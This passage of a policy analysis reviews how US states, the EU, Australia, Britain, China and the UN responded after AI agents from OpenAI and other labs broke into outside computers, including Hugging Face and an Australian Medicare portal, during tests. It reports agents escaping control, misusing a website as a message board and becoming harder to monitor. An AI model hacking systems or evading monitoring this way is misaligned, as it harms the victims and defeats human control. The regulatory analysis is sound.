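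Two states followed up with subpoenas to OpenAI, according to Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*. Alabama issued one on August 20 to find out whether the company had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Its attorney general, Steve Marshall, called the breach an "AI lab leak" (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a Democrat, announced an investigation in early September and served a subpoena covering several incidents on September 30. The subpoenas are enforceable in court, but they only require OpenAI to hand over documents, not to change how it tests or trains models.

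Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, went much further on September 28, when he asked a state court in Highlands County to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). His motion cited the Hugging Face breach, attempted hacks of US government websites and news reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking into tens of thousands of incidents. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) adds that most of the incidents examined so far were not known to have done real harm. OpenAI had just paused its most advanced training, and Altman had spoken in favour of slowing down. Florida's lawyers used this against the company, arguing that "they have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

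If the court agreed, OpenAI could no longer end its pause whenever it liked. But the motion was part of a lawsuit Florida had filed in June, before the breach, about the design and marketing of ChatGPT. It also asks the court to keep minors off ChatGPT, protect young children's data and restrict the chatbot's use of first-person language. A judge could easily grant the requests about children, which are ordinary consumer protection, and leave model development alone. Florida would then have a strong order that didn't address the danger raised by the breach.

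An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company wanted state policies to cover the whole industry, "not just one company". The objection is fair because models from Anthropic, Google and Meta had also broken into other organisations' computers. A dispute over which court should hear the case had already delayed it, and a federal judge sent it back to the state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). No ruling on the motion appears to have been reported by early December.

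State lawsuits have changed a powerful industry before. Mississippi sued the tobacco companies in 1994, dozens of states followed, and in 1998 the largest companies settled with 46 states, agreeing to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop aiming advertisements at children. The settlement was binding and lasted, but it took four and a half years to reach, and cigarettes hardly changed in the meantime.

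### California's reporting law and its expert report

OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, so California can regulate them more directly than Alabama can. Since January 2026, its law SB 53 has required frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Similar laws in New York and Illinois, which set a 72-hour limit, take effect at the beginning of 2027.

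Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the break-ins clearly met the definition of a critical safety incident, which is essentially the same in all three states. Under California's version, for example, losing control of a model counts only if somebody is killed or injured. The law therefore leaves out most near misses, which are the least harmful warnings to learn from. The federal guidance of October covers near misses, but companies are free to ignore it. A state could fix both problems by putting the federal definition into its own binding law.

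An expert report that Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned proposes far more than reporting requirements. Kornbluh (2026), who campaigns for stricter rules, writes in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that the report's proposals would require developers to prove they can shut down their models, let the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model, and have state-licensed auditors continuously oversee the largest developers.

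These are only recommendations, but Newsom has acted on this kind of advice before. An earlier group of experts reported to him in June 2025, and he signed SB 53 that September. But he leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them. They may also have to deal with the Trump administration, which has opposed state AI laws.

### Europe's exemption for research

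The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, to deal with uses of AI such as facial recognition. Legislators later added rules requiring developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce serious risks, keep their models secure, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

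The Act largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. This exemption makes more sense for university experiments, which rarely endanger anyone outside the laboratory, than for tests of AI agents that can leave the laboratory and hack a company. OpenAI can argue that the Act did not apply when its agents broke into Hugging Face, because they were taking a test.

The Commission can reasonably reply that only one of the two models in the test was unreleased, according to the attorneys general's letter, and that the exemption is harder to claim for a model customers can already use. The Act also requires developers to assess risks that may come from developing a powerful model, not only from selling or using it. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the incidents could count as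 a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Legal experts doubted in October that the Act reaches that far, and the EU's courts may have to decide.

The duty to report incidents is just as unclear. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of fundamental rights. The Hugging Face breach arguably caused none of these. The Commission says cybersecurity breaches count too, but its guidance isn't binding.

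OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. It did not report two other incidents, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In one, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. In the other, they targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May, and independent researchers made the case public in September. OpenAI said the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit a security flaw. If OpenAI decides for itself which incidents are serious, the AI Office will hear mainly about incidents that would have become public anyway.

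### Enforcement since August

The Commission gained its power to enforce these duties on August 2. It can now demand documents, test models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly sales. A hypothetical company with yearly sales of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, or about 11 days of sales. Anthropic was planning to sell shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so a fine of that size might not worry its investors much, but losing access to the European market would be far more serious.

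By early September, the Commission had made its first reported use of the new powers by asking several leading developers about security and other matters, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about the break-ins. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

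Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, and that these could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

Staffing could limit what the Commission finds. The unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If OpenAI and Anthropic handed over records of 20,000 incidents, a low reading of "tens of thousands", and each took an hour to review, the whole unit would need about 14 weeks with no other work. It will have to let the companies sort the incidents, or find a way to check samples. In June, before OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission appointed 60 outside scientists to advise it for two-year terms. They held a special meeting on October 9 about models escaping control.

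An amendment relaxing another part of the EU's AI Act took effect on July 27, six days after OpenAI's admission. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028. The breach almost certainly came too late to affect the amendment, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025. The postponed duties also apply mainly to uses of AI such as hiring and medical devices, and developers of frontier models still had to meet the duties relevant to the break-ins.

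European leaders have been less sure about writing stricter rules. In September, commissioners discussed whether tougher measures would hurt Europe economically and geopolitically if no one else followed, according to Parekh. French president Emmanuel Macron warned in 2025 that Europe could end up with the world's best AI regulations and no AI companies to apply them to.

### Australia as a victim

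In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach before emailing a general public inbox to tell the government. The government found out in September. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its early findings sooner.

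The company responsible had admitted what happened, which made attribution unusually easy. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In November, Information Age reported that the government was planning a crackdown on AI.

This may be the best evidence from 2026 that an incident can change a government's direction. In December 2025 the same government had set aside its earlier plan for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI and decided to rely mostly on existing laws. However, the new plan had not yet been carried out, and it is hard to separate the effect of the Medicare breach from that of other news that autumn. Australia's influence over the developers is also limited. A law that punished late reports of attacks on Australian computers would give companies a reason to promptly warn the right person, but it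 would do little to stop an agent in California from escaping.

### Britain, China and the United Nations

Britain had more expertise than Australia when the incidents became public. Its AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since 2023 but is not a regulator. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, admitted at the Labour Party's conference in September that "testing is good but clearly insufficient". *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Narayan wanted countries to strengthen their defences and agree on principles in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20.

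Labour had promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto, so an incident might have been a chance to introduce them. Narayan's emphasis on defence makes more sense given that he was much more concerned about cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons than about human extinction. He said it would take a series of severe "logical loops" to get from a disobedient model to an existential threat. Stronger networks are a natural response to better-equipped hackers, but someone who fears losing control of AI would want limits on the models and would think Narayan's answer could at best reduce the harm.

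China's most relevant rules date from before the incidents. Since 2023 it has required many public AI services to pass a security assessment and register with the government. These rules do not apply to companies that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public. They would therefore have the same gap as the EU's Act if a Chinese developer's agent escaped from an internal test, although Chinese officials have many informal ways to pressure a company. China also proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI in July 2025, a year before the Hugging Face breach.

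The United Nations had likewise set up its main response in advance. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks and opportunities. Governments told it to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger but not tell them what to do about it. President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control AI.

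The EU renewed its push for a global agreement after Republicans lost Congress in November, and Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 after the financial crisis. That board coordinates national regulators but cannot compel them to act, so an AI version would depend on countries having strong rules of their own.

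### Why the responses differed

Whether officials already had the legal power to act best explains the differences in speed. The attorneys general wrote to OpenAI within two weeks of its admission, and the Commission was using its new powers about a month after they began, neither needing a new law. Britain and Australia would have needed new laws to impose similar duties on frontier developers, and both were still discussing plans and principles in the autumn.

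Being a victim seems to have affected a government's willingness to act more than how quickly it acted. Australia had the most direct grievance and appears to have changed its policy the most, but it had few tools ready.

Hosting the developers could make a government more or less likely to act. California can inspect and license companies on its own territory, but it also depends on their taxes and jobs. It did not sign the August letter, but it opened its own investigation a month later. Alabama and Florida had less tax revenue and fewer jobs at stake. The EU has few frontier developers of its own to protect, though its leaders still worry about falling further behind.

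Many smaller countries were waiting for the United States and China to set the tone, according to Parekh. Waiting makes sense for a country whose own rules would only make companies leave its market, but it also means that inaction in Washington leads to inaction elsewhere, because each government can use the others to justify its own. The EU is the main exception, since few developers would want to give up a market of about 450 million people.

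These explanations overlap too much for anyone to separate them with so few governments. The EU, for example, had both a law in force and a market large enough to make companies obey it. It is easier to work out which measures the incidents could have caused:

| Measure | Before OpenAI's admission on July 21 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforcement powers | Legislators had set the date in 2024 | Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic; formal investigations in preparation |
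| Delay of the EU's high-risk duties | Proposed in November 2025 | Took effect as planned |
| EU action plan on cybersecurity and AI | Published on July 7 | More capacity to test models, due by 2027 |
| Florida's lawsuit | Filed in June over ChatGPT | Request to halt new models |
| Alabama and California subpoenas | None over the break-ins | Issued in August and September |
| Australia's crackdown | Mandatory guardrails set aside | Being planned |

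Officials mostly responded to the incidents with powers and cases they already had. Even the new state investigations began with some work already done. A coalition of 42 states had already subpoenaed OpenAI on June 12 about its advertising and the ways it keeps users engaged, according to Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*.

### The two strongest responses by the five tests

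The EU's enforcement of the AI Act and Florida's request to the court were the strongest of these responses because either could force a developer to change how it builds models, though neither had done so by early December.

The EU moved promptly at first, but almost five months after the breach it had not yet opened a formal investigation. Its powers are binding and cover every large developer that sells in Europe. The Commission can take a dangerous model off the market, so these powers could be sufficient if the AI Office had the staff to use them. They should also last, since only new EU legislation can remove them. The main doubt is whether they address the cause. Most of the known break-ins began in internal tests, and the Act does not cover those tests if its research exemption applies to them.

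Florida's request is better aimed in this respect, because it would apply to the development of new models and not just to their sale. The state also made it fairly promptly, just over two months after OpenAI's admission. But the request binds nobody unless a judge grants it, and any order would be temporary and cover only OpenAI. The company's competitors could carry on as before, and might even benefit.

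A formal EU investigation would at least make the Commission take a position on whether a test still counts as research after the developer's agents have broken into someone else's computers. If the research exemption covers such tests, legislators would have to amend the Act to regulate them. The amendment that delayed the high-risk duties took about eight months from proposal to taking effect, even though much of the industry supported it.
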